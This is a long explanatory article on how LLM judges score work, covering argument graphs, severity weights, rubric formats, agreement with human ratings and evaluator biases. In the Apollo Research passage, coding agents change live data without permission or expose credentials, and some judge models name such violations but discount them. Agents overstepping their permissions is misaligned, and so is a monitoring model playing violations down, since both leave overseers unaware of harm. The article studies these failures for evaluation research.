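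Splitting one objection into two still affects the result. If the judge described the overdose as two flaws, a risk of liver failure and a breach of the daily limit, and gave each a strength of 0.8, A would rise to 0.96 and the result would fall to 0.34. Each half would need a strength of about 0.55 to leave the result unchanged. Ng and colleagues collect arguments from several models and can merge those with similar meanings, which removes some of this double counting.

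The same rule can be applied to the bus contract example, in which the night taxi scheme only weakens an objection. Suppose the contract starts with a strength of 0.5 and the loss of evening routes attacks it with a strength of 0.6. The contract's strength falls to 0.2. If the night taxi scheme attacks that objection with a strength of 0.5, the objection's strength drops to 0.3 and the contract's rises to 0.35.

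Han and colleagues weight the links separately, since an argument can be true but barely relevant. An argument with a strength of 0.9 and a link weight of 0.2 contributes only 0.18.

### Having a model build the graph

Someone has to supply the arguments and their strengths. In ArgLLM, a method that Freedman and colleagues published in 2025, a language model does both:

1. The model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. It can then write an argument for and against each of those.
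2. It gives each argument a base strength.
3. A fixed rule such as DF-QuAD calculates the final strength of the claim.
4. The program accepts the claim if the result is at least 0.5.

Each side gets the same number of arguments, so a count of the direct arguments would always be tied. The verdict therefore depends on the arguments' strengths, the starting value and the second layer of arguments.

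Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026) turned the method into a web application, *ArgLLM-App*, with up to four arguments on each side. In the graph for the claim that Ukraine will join the EU before 2030, for example, users who disagree with an argument's strength can move a slider or add an argument, and the program recalculates the result.

Ng and colleagues let each model write up to three arguments per claim or argument, and have a different model rate them. The rater chooses one of seven verbal labels, from "certain" to "uncertain", and a fixed table converts the label into a number. No model rates its own arguments, but the researchers still had to choose the numbers in the table.

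The starting value can also change the verdict. It may be a neutral 0.5 or a model's initial confidence in the claim. With the same three arguments about the fever answer, a starting value of 0.6 gives 0.6 × 0.84 = 0.504, just enough to accept the answer.

In a real case from Han and colleagues, the question was whether one side had won a debate about performance-enhancing drugs in sport. The graph raised a model's initial confidence from 0.385 to 0.526, which gave the correct verdict. Without the links from two rebuttals, the result would have been 0.492 and the verdict wrong. The exact strengths matter when results are this close. In their tests, ArgLLM was less accurate on debates than asking a model directly.

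### Where do the weights come from?

Many severity weights are conventions. Magdy and colleagues took their weights of 1, 5 and 25 from MQM. Zhan and colleagues replaced the usual weights with 1, 2 and 3. Agreement with human rankings of translations, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by an average of 0.2 and 0.3 points for the two larger judge models and fell by 0.7 for one of the smaller ones. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the change was small because the order of the penalties stayed the same.

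That can't be the whole explanation, because the order also stays the same when the weight of a major error falls from 5 to 3, even though that change breaks the tie between the two 100-word texts. The choice of weights affects only some comparisons. If one text has at least as many errors as another at or above every level of severity, and more for at least one level, it is worse under any weights that rise with severity. One critical error is therefore always worse than one major error, but whether one major error is worse than five minor ones depends on the weights. The new weights may have made little difference because few of the translations differed in ways that depend on the weights.

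Experts can set the weights, as the physicians did for HealthBench, but experts who agree about an answer may not agree about the weights. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) points out that the physicians who checked the grading decided only whether answers met the criteria. Their agreement therefore can't show whether an answer should lose 10 points or 5 for failing to send someone to hospital. *GAPS* criticises HealthBench's weights for lacking a clear rationale and derives its own criteria from clinical guidelines, but someone still had to decide how heavily to penalise a second-best treatment compared with a missing detail.

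A third option is to fit the weights to outcomes. For translations, a regression could predict readers' overall ratings from the number of errors at each level:

rating = a − b₁ × minor − b₂ × major − b₃ × critical

If the fit gave b₁ = 0.2 and b₂ = 1.2, a major error would weigh six times as much as a minor one. The worst errors are usually the rarest. If one translation in 100 has a critical error, a sample of 200 will contain only about two, so the largest weight will be estimated from the fewest examples. Weights fitted to ratings also reproduce the readers' own sense of severity. Fitting them to actual harm would avoid this, but it requires records of what happened to people who followed the advice.

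Finally, the judge can set the weights itself, as in ArgLLM. The weights can then vary from case to case, so a wrong digit can count for more in a dose than in a page number. But they will also reflect any misjudgement of severity, like GPT-4o's when it rated a wrong clothing colour about as bad as a wrong age.

In all four cases, the result still depends on someone's judgement of severity. If each merit in the fever answer weighs 1, the answer passes when the overdose weighs less than 2 and fails when it weighs more, so a person who sets the weight at 5 has decided that the answer fails. Weighting is better than a bare score because this decision is visible, applies equally to every answer and can be changed without running the judge again.

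It is therefore useful to report the range of weights for which a verdict holds. People who would give the overdose a weight of 5 and people who would give it 100 both reject the answer, so they don't need to agree on the weight. For the flood barrier, reasonable people might disagree about whether forty lost homes matter more than the town's safety. They can use a weighted count to find the weight they disagree about, but not to decide who is right.

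## Which method agrees best with people and known outcomes?

No method agrees best in every comparison. A direct overall verdict is usually close to the best, and a plain count of arguments does somewhat worse. A weighted argument graph improves agreement on some tasks and reduces it on others. Most gaps between methods are a few percentage points, and building a method badly can lower its agreement by more than that.

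### Predicting who won a debate

Han and colleagues tested their methods on 2,186 predictions whose outcomes were already known. The cases came from six collections: online arguments in which a reply did or did not change someone's mind, two sets of debates with a declared winner, live debates won by the side that gained more audience support, US Supreme Court cases, and Wikipedia discussions about deleting an article. The task for each method was to classify a statement such as "the affirmative side wins" as true or false. The researchers first removed any text that gave away the result.

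Where the table gives a range, the two figures are for one and two layers of arguments.

| Method | How it reaches a verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ArgLLM | Weighs arguments that a model thinks up for and against the outcome | 64.6–65.7% |
| Speaker Voting | Counts the speakers' arguments for and against | 71.8% |
| Direct answer | DeepSeek-V4-Flash reads the debate and answers | 74.4% |
| Text-Judge | An LLM reads the speakers' arguments and answers | 73.9–75.1% |
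| Graph-Judge | An LLM also sees the links, strengths and starting score | 74.8–75.1% |
| Majority vote | Takes the majority of five direct answers | 76.4% |
| Direct score | Perplexity Decider, a model that returns scores instead of text, rates the outcome | 77.0% |
| Weighted graph | Starts from Decider's score and adjusts it using the speakers' arguments | 78.3–78.4% |

Speaker Voting, Text-Judge, Graph-Judge and the weighted graph all used the same generated arguments, so comparing them is fairest. Reading the arguments was two to three points better than counting them, so counting lost some useful information, but surprisingly little.

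The Wikipedia cases make most of the methods look better than they are. People in those discussions usually say which result they want, and the direct methods and the weighted graph all got more than 97% of these 500 cases right. On the other five collections combined, the weighted graph got 72.7% of cases right, Decider's direct score 70.8% and DeepSeek's direct answers 67.6%.

The weighted graph also used a second model, Decider, to supply the starting score, while DeepSeek wrote and rated the arguments. When DeepSeek supplied the starting score too, the graph's accuracy fell to 75.3%. This is one point better than DeepSeek's direct answers and one point worse than a majority vote of five such answers. The vote also takes much less work, because a two-layer graph for a debate with eight speakers requires the model to write and rate 24 arguments.

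Han and colleagues also removed parts of the two-layer graph to see what each contributed. Replacing Decider's score with a neutral starting value of 0.5 lowered accuracy from 78.4% to 74.8%. Using one combined rating for an argument's strength and relevance, instead of two separate ratings, lowered it from 78.4% to 76.7%. Both changes together lowered it to 72.4%.

That last version differs from ArgLLM mainly in where the arguments come from. Both start at 0.5 and combine strengths with the DF-QuAD rule, but that version builds its arguments around the debate's participants, while ArgLLM has the model generate arguments on both sides. ArgLLM did nearly eight points worse, a bigger loss than came from removing either of the other two parts, so a good rule for weighing arguments did not make up for a poorer set of arguments.

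The graph helped most when Decider's predictions were less certain. Where Decider gave one of the two outcomes a probability of at least 0.8, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. Overall, it corrected 31 more errors than it introduced, so its net gain among the less certain cases must have been 39. There were roughly 900 of those cases, so accuracy on them rose by about four percentage points. Using the graph only on those cases would have been more accurate overall and saved most of the work.

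### Checking facts

The weighted graph did worse at fact-checking. Han and colleagues tested it on claims from three collections, with five or ten retrieved passages per claim, making six settings. DeepSeek, given the passages and asked to answer directly, was more accurate than the graph in four of them. Jev, another model that returns scores, was more accurate than the graph in all six. On CONFACT, a collection in which sources contradict each other, DeepSeek's accuracy with five passages was 76.9%, compared with 70.4% for the graph.

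A different use of arguments worked better on CONFACT. The method treats each passage as an argument. When two passages contradict each other, the more credible one counts as attacking the other, and a fixed rule determines which passages survive these attacks. DeepSeek then receives all the passages, their credibility scores and the list of survivors, and makes the decision itself.

One claim was that a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A news headline described a burn, but the report later said that the man had torn his oesophagus by vomiting. Jev gave the headline a credibility of 0.40 and the later passage 0.62, so the later passage defeated the headline. DeepSeek wrongly accepted the claim when given only the passages, but rejected it when also given the scores and the list.

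With ten passages per claim, this method raised accuracy on CONFACT from 78.2% to 80.3%. Giving the model the list of survivors without the scores lowered it to 76.7%. On the other two collections, the full method did slightly worse than plain reading unless the researchers used it only for claims with at least one defeated passage. Most claims had none, so the list gave the model no information.

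### One rubric or many small questions?

Most of the work that LLM judges grade has no winner, only an expert's mark. At the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways to reproduce such marks:

- *Single rubric*: the judge gets the whole rubric in one prompt and gives one score.
- *List of items*: the judge answers a separate yes-or-no question about each required element, and a program adds up the answers.
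- *Separate criteria*: a model splits the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and a program fits their weights to artificial examples.
- *Rewritten rubric*: a model writes a more detailed rubric for the judge to use.
- *Optimised prompt*: a program tries many versions of the instructions and keeps the one that works best on artificial examples.

They used 235 school essays, 596 chatbot replies to harmful requests, 48 answers to specialised biology questions and 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA. The table shows the average distance from the experts' marks across five judge models, as a percentage of the scale.

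| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 12.9 | 11.9 | 16.8 | 5.8 |
| List of items | – | – | 14.6 | 9.2 |
| Separate criteria | 15.6 | 25.7 | – | – |
| Rewritten rubric | 13.5 | 45.4 | 18.2 | 11.7 |
| Optimised prompt | 25.8 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 19.0 |

The single rubric had the smallest error on three of the four tests. Its lead was large on the harmful requests and small on the essays, where GPT-4.1's error was 13.4% with the single rubric and 13.6% with separate criteria. No test used both the list of items and the separate criteria, so the results don't show which of those two is more accurate.

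The report's main figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing the five judge models with weaker ones. Both groups used a single rubric, so the figure doesn't compare methods.

The list of items is the method closest to an argument count. It did best on the biology answers, where an expert's list could have up to 22 items. There it made the three smaller models more accurate and the two larger ones slightly less accurate. Claude 3.5 Haiku improved most, with its error falling from 26.3% to 15.5%. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to check many requirements in one prompt. But on the DNA orders, the list made all five models less accurate.

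The poor results for optimised prompts may only show that some of those prompts were bad. On the DNA orders, four of the five models had exactly the same error and standard error with the optimised prompt, probably because they all gave the same scores whatever the record contained.

The researchers also used dated models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku) and left out reasoning models, which may cope better with long rubrics. Experts gave each essay one holistic mark, so a method that does the same may have had an advantage. The biology experts worked from lists, which may partly explain why lists did well in biology.

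Three people without special training also graded some of the essays, and three others graded the biology answers. Their errors were 15.9% on the essays and 18.7% on the biology answers, compared with 13.4% and 12.0% for GPT-4.1 with a single rubric. After allowing for differences between individual graders, only the difference on the essays was statistically significant.

### A judge's score and its own list of errors

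A judge can also give a score and list the flaws in the same reply. The two records then come from the same model, prompt and item. Kimura and Suzuki (2026), in *Text-Only vs. Image-Aware VLM Judges for Manga Translation Evaluation*, collected both for 180 pages of a Japanese medical comic and its official English translation. Their main judge, Gemini 3 Flash, listed the errors on each page, labelled each one neutral, minor or major, and gave the page a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers also calculated a penalty from the list:

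penalty = 100 × (minor errors + 5 × major errors) / number of English words

A 50-word page with two minor errors gets a penalty of 4, and one with a single major error gets 10. Neutral errors add no penalty.

They repeated this with two other models, and ran each model with and without the page image. Across all these runs, the ranking agreement between score and penalty was 0.82, but the Pearson correlation, which is high only if the two numbers rise and fall in proportion, was 0.49. Part of the difference comes from dividing by length, which makes an error count for more on a short page, while a judge might take off the same number of points whatever the page's length.

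The averages agreed much better. Adding the page image and some instructions for using it cut both the points Gemini deducted and the penalty by 21%, so either record would have led to the same conclusion about the image. However, the judge was instructed to start from 100, subtract more for major errors, and give the list before the score. Without those instructions, a judge's score might follow its list less closely.

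None of this shows whether the score or the penalty is closer to a reader's opinion, because nobody rated the pages. Six students did compare the error lists that Gemini made with and without the image, on 40 pages. In 87 comparisons they preferred the list made without the image, in 73 they preferred the one made with it, and in 80 they called a tie. On 14 pages, no option got more than three of the six votes.

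The benefit of the image was much clearer in a test with known errors. The researchers made 75 faulty translations that looked plausible without the picture. In one, "his beard" became "my beard", although the picture shows a doctor looking at a patient. Adding only the page image raised the share of these errors that Gemini found from 58% to 82%. The image seemed to make no difference when judged by the students' preferences alone, because few ordinary translation errors depend on the picture.

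The students also gave a median rating of only 2.5 out of 5 for how clearly the rules explained what to do when accuracy, natural English and fit with the picture conflicted. With unclear rules, a problem in many human standards, two students could see the same errors and still prefer different lists.

### Pairs, single scores and expert taste

In *TASTE*, the test with pairs of AI safety proposals, Fable 5 did about as well comparing two proposals (60%) as scoring them one at a time (58%). Longer reasoning made a bigger difference, adding 12 points in each format over the lowest effort setting (48% and 46%). None of the other models that Baig and colleagues tested this way improved in both formats.

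With 92 pairs, each model's accuracy is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, so the test can't reliably rank models whose scores differ by only a few points. The newest models Baig and colleagues tested were no better. Kimi K3 and Opus 5, both released more than a month after Fable 5, scored 59% and 51%.

The human figure of 77% comes from ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

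| Judgements included | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Only those made with strong confidence | 59% | 68% |

The rise from 53% to 68% needed both discussion and confidence, since discussion alone did not help and confidence alone helped only a little. Part of the rise may come from selecting easier cases, because the researchers were strongly confident about only a minority of the proposals.

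Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs in which the confident researcher's two scores differed by at least two points. For proposals that answered the same question, this raised agreement from 68% to 83%. Agreement on the final set, which mostly pairs proposals written for different questions, is an estimated 77%. That figure therefore describes how often researchers agree when one of them is confident of a large difference. Over all pairs of proposals for the same question, they agreed only slightly more often than chance.

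The estimate is also rough. Often no single researcher in the other group had scored both proposals, so the calculation combines one person's score for the first with another's for the second. This probably understates agreement slightly. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

The final labels also depend heavily on a few people. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model that shared this person's taste would have a large advantage. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, about ten minutes per proposal in total. A reader who commented on Baig and colleagues' summary doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion, and thought the models were at a disadvantage too because they wrote little and couldn't search the web.

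Recordings of the discussions show why the scores differed. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct either problem. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In another 21%, they gave different weights to importance, novelty and feasibility, or combined them differently. Discussion may not settle those cases, and a low agreement rate doesn't show which of these reasons caused it.

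### Human scores can lose the same information

Nearly all these comparisons treat a human score or preference as the right answer. But that score or preference may leave out the most important fact about the item, so a judge can match it without capturing that fact.

Suppose a busy doctor skims the fever answer, sees two good points and one doubtful one, and gives it a 7. Judge A also gives it a 7. Judge B gives it a 2 and writes that the paracetamol dose could cause liver failure. Measured against the doctor's score, A's error is 0 and B's is 5, even though only B noted the danger.

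The human marks for harmful requests in Dev and colleagues' study have a similar problem. Three people decided whether a chatbot had gone along with each request, and the mark, from 0 to 3, is the number who said yes. It doesn't measure how much harm the reply could do. An insulting message and help with a serious crime can both get a 3, so a judge could match every mark without distinguishing between the two.

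*TASTE* loses information in another way, because its final label records only which proposal was better and leaves out the researchers' comments, their three scores for each proposal and their stated confidence. A model can get the label right for a reason that none of the researchers would accept. Similarly, GPT-5 Pro's ratings of economics papers agreed well with experts' ratings, but its critiques missed some of the experts' concerns.

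Human scores contain random errors too, which limit how well any judge can match them. If two equally reliable people's scores have a correlation of r, and their errors are independent, even a perfect judge's scores would correlate with either person's at only √r. If r is 0.5, the limit is about 0.71. Averaging many people's scores raises this limit, but it can't recover information they all left out. For example, averaging one overall score from each of a hundred doctors gives a very precise result but doesn't identify which sentence is dangerous.

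Known outcomes don't depend on a rater's scoring habits, but they leave out just as much as ratings do. In the live debates that Han and colleagues used, the outcome is which side gained more support, and no method predicted more than 60% of these cases correctly. The outcome can't show whether this is because the models judge arguments poorly or because audiences respond to something other than the arguments. It also can't show whether a method noticed a serious flaw in the winning side's case.

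To test whether a method keeps this kind of detail, researchers need cases where the detail is known but the overall score doesn't reveal it. For example, doctors might give a 7 to two health answers, one vague but safe, the other useful except that it recommends an overdose. A method that gives both answers the same result has missed this difference, even though it agrees perfectly with the doctors' ratings.

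## How does evaluator bias enter each method?

Bias makes a score too high or too low. In a written rationale, bias affects which facts the judge mentions and how it describes them, and whoever reads or codes the text can add their own bias. In an argument count, bias affects which points the judge lists and which it merges. Each of the usual corrections removes only one or two of these biases.

### Harsh and lenient scores

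In Apollo Research's study, an AI agent inserted failures, such as exposed passwords or unauthorised deletions, into real sessions of AI coding agents, producing 2,904 sessions. The 16 judges knew which type of failure to look for, but not where it was or how severe it was meant to be. The table shows some of their severity ratings in two cases.

| Judge | Agent changed live data without permission (reference: 8) | Agent saved a public website token in a file (reference: 2) |
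|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

In the first case, Sonnet 4.6 named the bug-fixing agent's violation but discounted it. In the second case, any visitor to the website could see the token, and the agent correctly noted that it was not a secret.

The reference scores for the two cases are six points apart, but Sonnet 4.6 gave both a 2 and GPT-5.5 gave both a 7, so adding a constant to either judge's scores could not correct both cases. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, but the tendencies were general. Claude models often identified a violation and then discounted it, especially if the work looked local or internal. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 discounted violations less, but even their scores were on average no higher than the reference scores.

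The references also came from several models, which were told what the inserted failure was and scored and reviewed each session in stages. The researchers adjusted this process until it matched their own view in 99 of 100 cases they checked. A judge therefore does well in this study by agreeing with other models. If one provider's models did most of the labelling, that provider's judges would look better calibrated than they are.

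*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) reports a simpler kind of leniency. Models from three providers reviewed 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The conference had rejected 100, accepted 100 as posters and accepted 100 for talks. These are the median ratings.

| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
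| Human reviewers, averaged per paper | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

On this scale, 4 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it, so Gemini would have accepted a typical rejected paper. Subtracting two points would make its medians match the other models'.

The human reviewers rated papers chosen for talks significantly higher than posters, but none of the models did. This comparison favours the humans, because the conference drew on their ratings in its decisions. The human figure is also an average over several reviewers, while each model gave one rating and had only six values to choose from.

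Harshness also depends on the prompt. Overton, in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-OSS 120B rate explanations written by four models, then added three lines to the prompt telling it to be a harsh but fair evaluator. The average coherence rating fell by 0.4 to 0.5 points out of 5 for three of the models. For GPT-OSS's own explanations it fell by 1.2 points, which moved them from third place to last. The scores also became more spread out, but Overton had no human ratings to show whether they became more accurate.

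### Halo effects

A halo effect occurs when a judge's general impression of an answer influences the scores it gives for separate qualities. For example, the fever answer's clear layout might also raise its safety score. Five sub-scores may then mostly repeat one impression, even though they look like five pieces of evidence.

Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation that remains between a judge's sub-scores after allowing for the essay's quality and the judge's harshness. Asking for each sub-score in a separate prompt cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 in six of the cheaper judges. Human raters also show halo. When judges and two trained human raters marked the same English essays on the same traits, no judge showed more halo than the human rater who showed the most.

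### Favour for the judge's own answers

A judge may rate its own answers highly because they are good, so a fair test has to compare different judges' opinions of the same answer. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to every question, with the names hidden and the order random. Their main measure is

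rank bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model

If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, that model's bias is +2 places. All eight judges favoured their own answers, with an average bias of +1.22 places and a range from +0.32 for Qwen3.8 27B to +2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The measure slightly exaggerates the effect. When a judge moves its own answer up one place, it pushes the other seven down by an average of one seventh of a place. The other judges' favouritism therefore lowers the rank they give to each answer that isn't their own. Allowing for this reduces the effect from 1.22 places to about 1.07.

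Raw scores can completely hide a judge's bias toward its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers above 94% of the competing ones, yet on a scale of 0 to 5 it scored them 0.75 points lower than the other judges did. This can happen when a judge is harsh on every answer. If it gives its own answer a 3 and all the others a 2, while the other judges give its answer a 3.75, it appears biased against itself even though it ranked its own answer first.

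The judges may have been responding to the answers themselves rather than to who wrote them. A model presumably writes the kind of answer it considers good, so it would tend to favour similar answers from any source. Ansari and colleagues had not yet finished their review by doctors, so it is not known whether each judge or the rest of the panel was closer to the truth.

An experiment without any generated text supports the same conclusion. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each chose 20 story elements at a time from a fixed list of 200, then rated their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. But the average advantage was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge harshness and excluded two judges that gave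 nearly everything the same scores. The models' choices were still distinctive enough that a simple classifier correctly identified the model about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) also reports less self-preference under a corrected measure. On one set of mathematics questions, the figure fell from 47% to 19% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 29% to 4% for Llama 3.3 70B. Any large figure for self-preference that doesn't allow for the quality of the answers is therefore suspect.

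### Which facts a rationale stresses

A rationale can be accurate in every detail and still be one-sided. In the changed-data case, Sonnet 4.6 stressed the successful fix, while the GPT models gave most weight to the unauthorised run. In the public-token case, GPT-5.4 Nano described a hypothetical worst-case exposure and gave a score of 8. Someone who read only one rationale would not know which facts another judge had given more weight.

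Longer rationales were no more reliable in Apollo Research's study. Average rationale length ranged from about 1,100 to 2,800 characters and had almost no correlation with the judges' ranking agreement (0.11) or average error (−0.08).

### How displayed reasoning persuades a judge

Reasoning can also bias whoever reads it. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked judges whether answers to 500 factual questions were correct. The judges saw the answers alone in one condition and with the reasoning of the model that wrote them, Qwen3 8B, in the other. According to the study's figures, Qwen3 8B had answered only 23% of the questions correctly.

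| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Correct answers rejected, answer only | Correct answers rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The reasoning led the weakest judge to accept most of the wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected far more of them, but it also rejected nearly half of the correct answers. Its accuracy still rose from 76% to 84% because most of the answers were wrong. On a set of easy mathematics problems, where 94% of the answers were correct, Qwen3 8B's accuracy as a judge rose from 75% to 95% when it saw the reasoning, but only because it accepted 99% of the answers.

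Tu and colleagues then inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start of the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. The share of answers that GPT-4o accepted fell from 49% to 18%, and the share that DeepSeek accepted fell from 24% to 1%. About 45% of the answers in this test were correct, so DeepSeek rejected nearly all the correct ones. The judges were reacting to how well the reasoning held together. Putting the same statements at the end had less effect on most judges.

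The study didn't test a judge reading another judge's rationale, but the same thing could easily happen there. A model that checks another judge's verdict should probably give its own verdict before it sees that judge's reasons.

### Bias in coding the text

Errors in coding free-text replies can be mistaken for a model's opinions. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models in 12 languages whether they agreed with statements about work. GPT-4o-mini labelled the replies, but a mistake in converting the labels to numbers recorded some disagreements in Russian, Arabic, Bengali and French as neutral. The mistake affected 4.92% of the replies, and the researchers corrected it. If they had missed it, the models would have appeared less opinionated in those languages than in others.

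A second model agreed with GPT-4o-mini's labels on 96% of a sample of 600 replies, which is reassuring, although two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. A model may also favour model-written text in general. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), an LLM judge gave reviews by GPT and Qwen much higher overall scores than reviews by people.

### What gets onto the list

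The same study shows how many of the human reviewers' concerns the models' reviews covered.

| Seriousness of the concern | Number of concerns | GPT | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 514 | 46% | 22% | 26% |
| Recommended | 1,536 | 34% | 23% | 22% |
| Minor | 382 | 12% | 1% | 2% |

The models mostly left out minor concerns, which is sensible, but they also missed more than half of the essential ones. If a model finds most of a proposal's merits but only half of its serious flaws, its count will be skewed towards the proposal even if every point it lists is correct.

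Models and people also tend to criticise different weaknesses. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez sorted the weaknesses listed in reviews by both into 14 themes. The models mentioned missing comparisons with other methods more often than people did, and the cost of computing less often. Counting the models' criticisms would therefore penalise a paper with few comparisons more than one with an expensive method.

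Merging similar arguments gives a biased judge another way to skew the count. A judge biased toward the flood barrier could merge the objections to it and count the benefits separately. This bias is hard to detect because each decision is defensible by itself.

Severity weights also let a judge's harshness affect the count. If a harsh judge labels a minor translation error as major, the usual weights make the penalty five times as large. The weights for merits don't change, so the balance shifts against the item.

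### Separating harshness from quality

Educational testing has long had a method for dealing with harsh and lenient examiners, the many-facet Rasch model. It treats each score as the result of several separate influences:

log(P(c + 1) / P(c)) = q − h − d − t(c)

P(c) is the probability that the judge gives score c, and P(c + 1) is the probability that it gives the next score up. The item's quality is q, the judge's harshness is h, the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion is d, and the difficulty of the step from c to c + 1 is t(c). A program finds the values of q, h, d and t(c) that best fit all the observed scores.

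This invented example uses a scale from 1 to 3 and a single criterion, so d = 0. The first step has difficulty −1 and the second has difficulty 1. When judge A (h = 0) scores answer X (q = 1), the right-hand side is 2 for the first step and 0 for the second. A score of 2 is therefore e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as a 1, and a 3 is as likely as a 2. The probabilities of scoring 1, 2 and 3 are 6%, 47% and 47%, and the average score is 2.40. The same calculation gives the other averages.

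| | Answer X (q = 1) | Answer Y (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A (h = 0) | 2.40 | 2.00 |
| Judge B (h = 1) | 2.00 | 1.60 |

If only evaluator B scored answer X and only evaluator A scored answer Y, both answers would average 2.00 and look equally good. The Rasch model can identify X as better if A and B have both scored some of the same other answers, because those scores show that B is harsher. If they have scored no answers in common, B's low scores could equally mean that B was given worse answers.

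Sunkavalli applied the Rasch model to 12 judges of Portuguese essays, setting the harshness of the human scores to 0. Llama 3.3 70B, at −0.38, was the only judge more lenient than the human scores, and Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest, at +2.34. For the same essay and criterion, Llama's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores were therefore about 15 times Sonnet's. Every judge had scored every essay, so simple averages put the judges in the same order. The Rasch model is more useful when each judge scores only some of the items.

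An estimate of a judge's harshness can quickly go out of date. Replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Rewording the English rubric changed the order of the judges considerably, but rewording the Portuguese one did not. Rescoring the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of five version changes reliably, so a regular check takes little work.

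Removing harshness also leaves many errors. Sunkavalli's correction, based on human-scored essays, cut one harsh judge's false fails to 10% of all essays but raised its false passes from 1% to 16%. Just over a quarter of the essays were still wrongly passed or failed.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fitted one Rasch model to human ratings of 1,600 news summaries and another to ratings by 17 LLM judges, then measured how far the ratings of each summary were from the models' predictions. The rank correlation between the human and LLM errors was only 0.09. The LLMs had particular trouble rating consistency with the source article, while people had more trouble with coherence.

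The basic model gives each judge only one harshness value, so it can't represent a judge that is lenient only towards itself. It also measures harshness relative to a chosen zero. If researchers set that zero at the judges' average, the model will not detect leniency that all the judges share.

### Swapping the order

Most other corrections change something that shouldn't matter and check whether the verdict changes. Ye, Wang and colleagues did this for 12 kinds of bias in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2025). For example, they made an answer longer without adding information, gave it an invented book citation, changed its emotional tone, or told the judge that 90% of people preferred it. They also reran the judge with nothing changed, because verdicts can vary between identical runs. If 95% of verdicts stay the same in a plain rerun and 80% stay the same with a fake citation, the citation accounts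 for a drop of roughly 15 percentage points.

Having the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders reveals position bias and also corrects for it. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 70% of the time. If one answer always comes first, it wins 70% of the comparisons. If the judge sees both orders, each answer wins 70% of the time when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, which averages to 50%.

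Swapping the order of the answers doesn't affect a judge's preference for something in the answer itself, such as its length. In Ansari and colleagues' study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.3 places better on average, even though the order was random. Some of that advantage may be deserved, since longer answers can contain more useful information. Correcting for position also didn't change how much the judges favoured their own answers.

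### Reversing the statement

Some models tend to agree with whatever the prompt states, and others tend to disagree. Guey and colleagues separate this tendency from a real preference by asking about each statement and its mirror image. Replies score from +2 for strong agreement to −2 for strong disagreement, and

preference = (score for the statement − score for its mirror image) / 2

GPT-5.2 scored −2.00 on "Male managers tend to be more effective than female managers" and −0.98 on the mirrored statement that female managers are more effective. Its preference is half the difference between the scores, (−2.00 + 0.98)/2 = −0.51, which is a modest lean towards female managers. The first score alone would look like a strong preference. The average of the two scores, −1.49, measures the model's reluctance to agree with either statement.

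Guey and colleagues' formula scores GPT-5.2 and most of the other models as disagreeing with both claims, but less strongly with the one about female managers. Guey and colleagues nevertheless describe results like this as a weak endorsement of that claim.

Llama 4 Maverick agreed that a five-day week benefits organisations more than a four-day week (+0.51), but it agreed more strongly with the opposite claim (+1.10). A survey that included only the first claim would have wrongly suggested that the model favours the five-day week.

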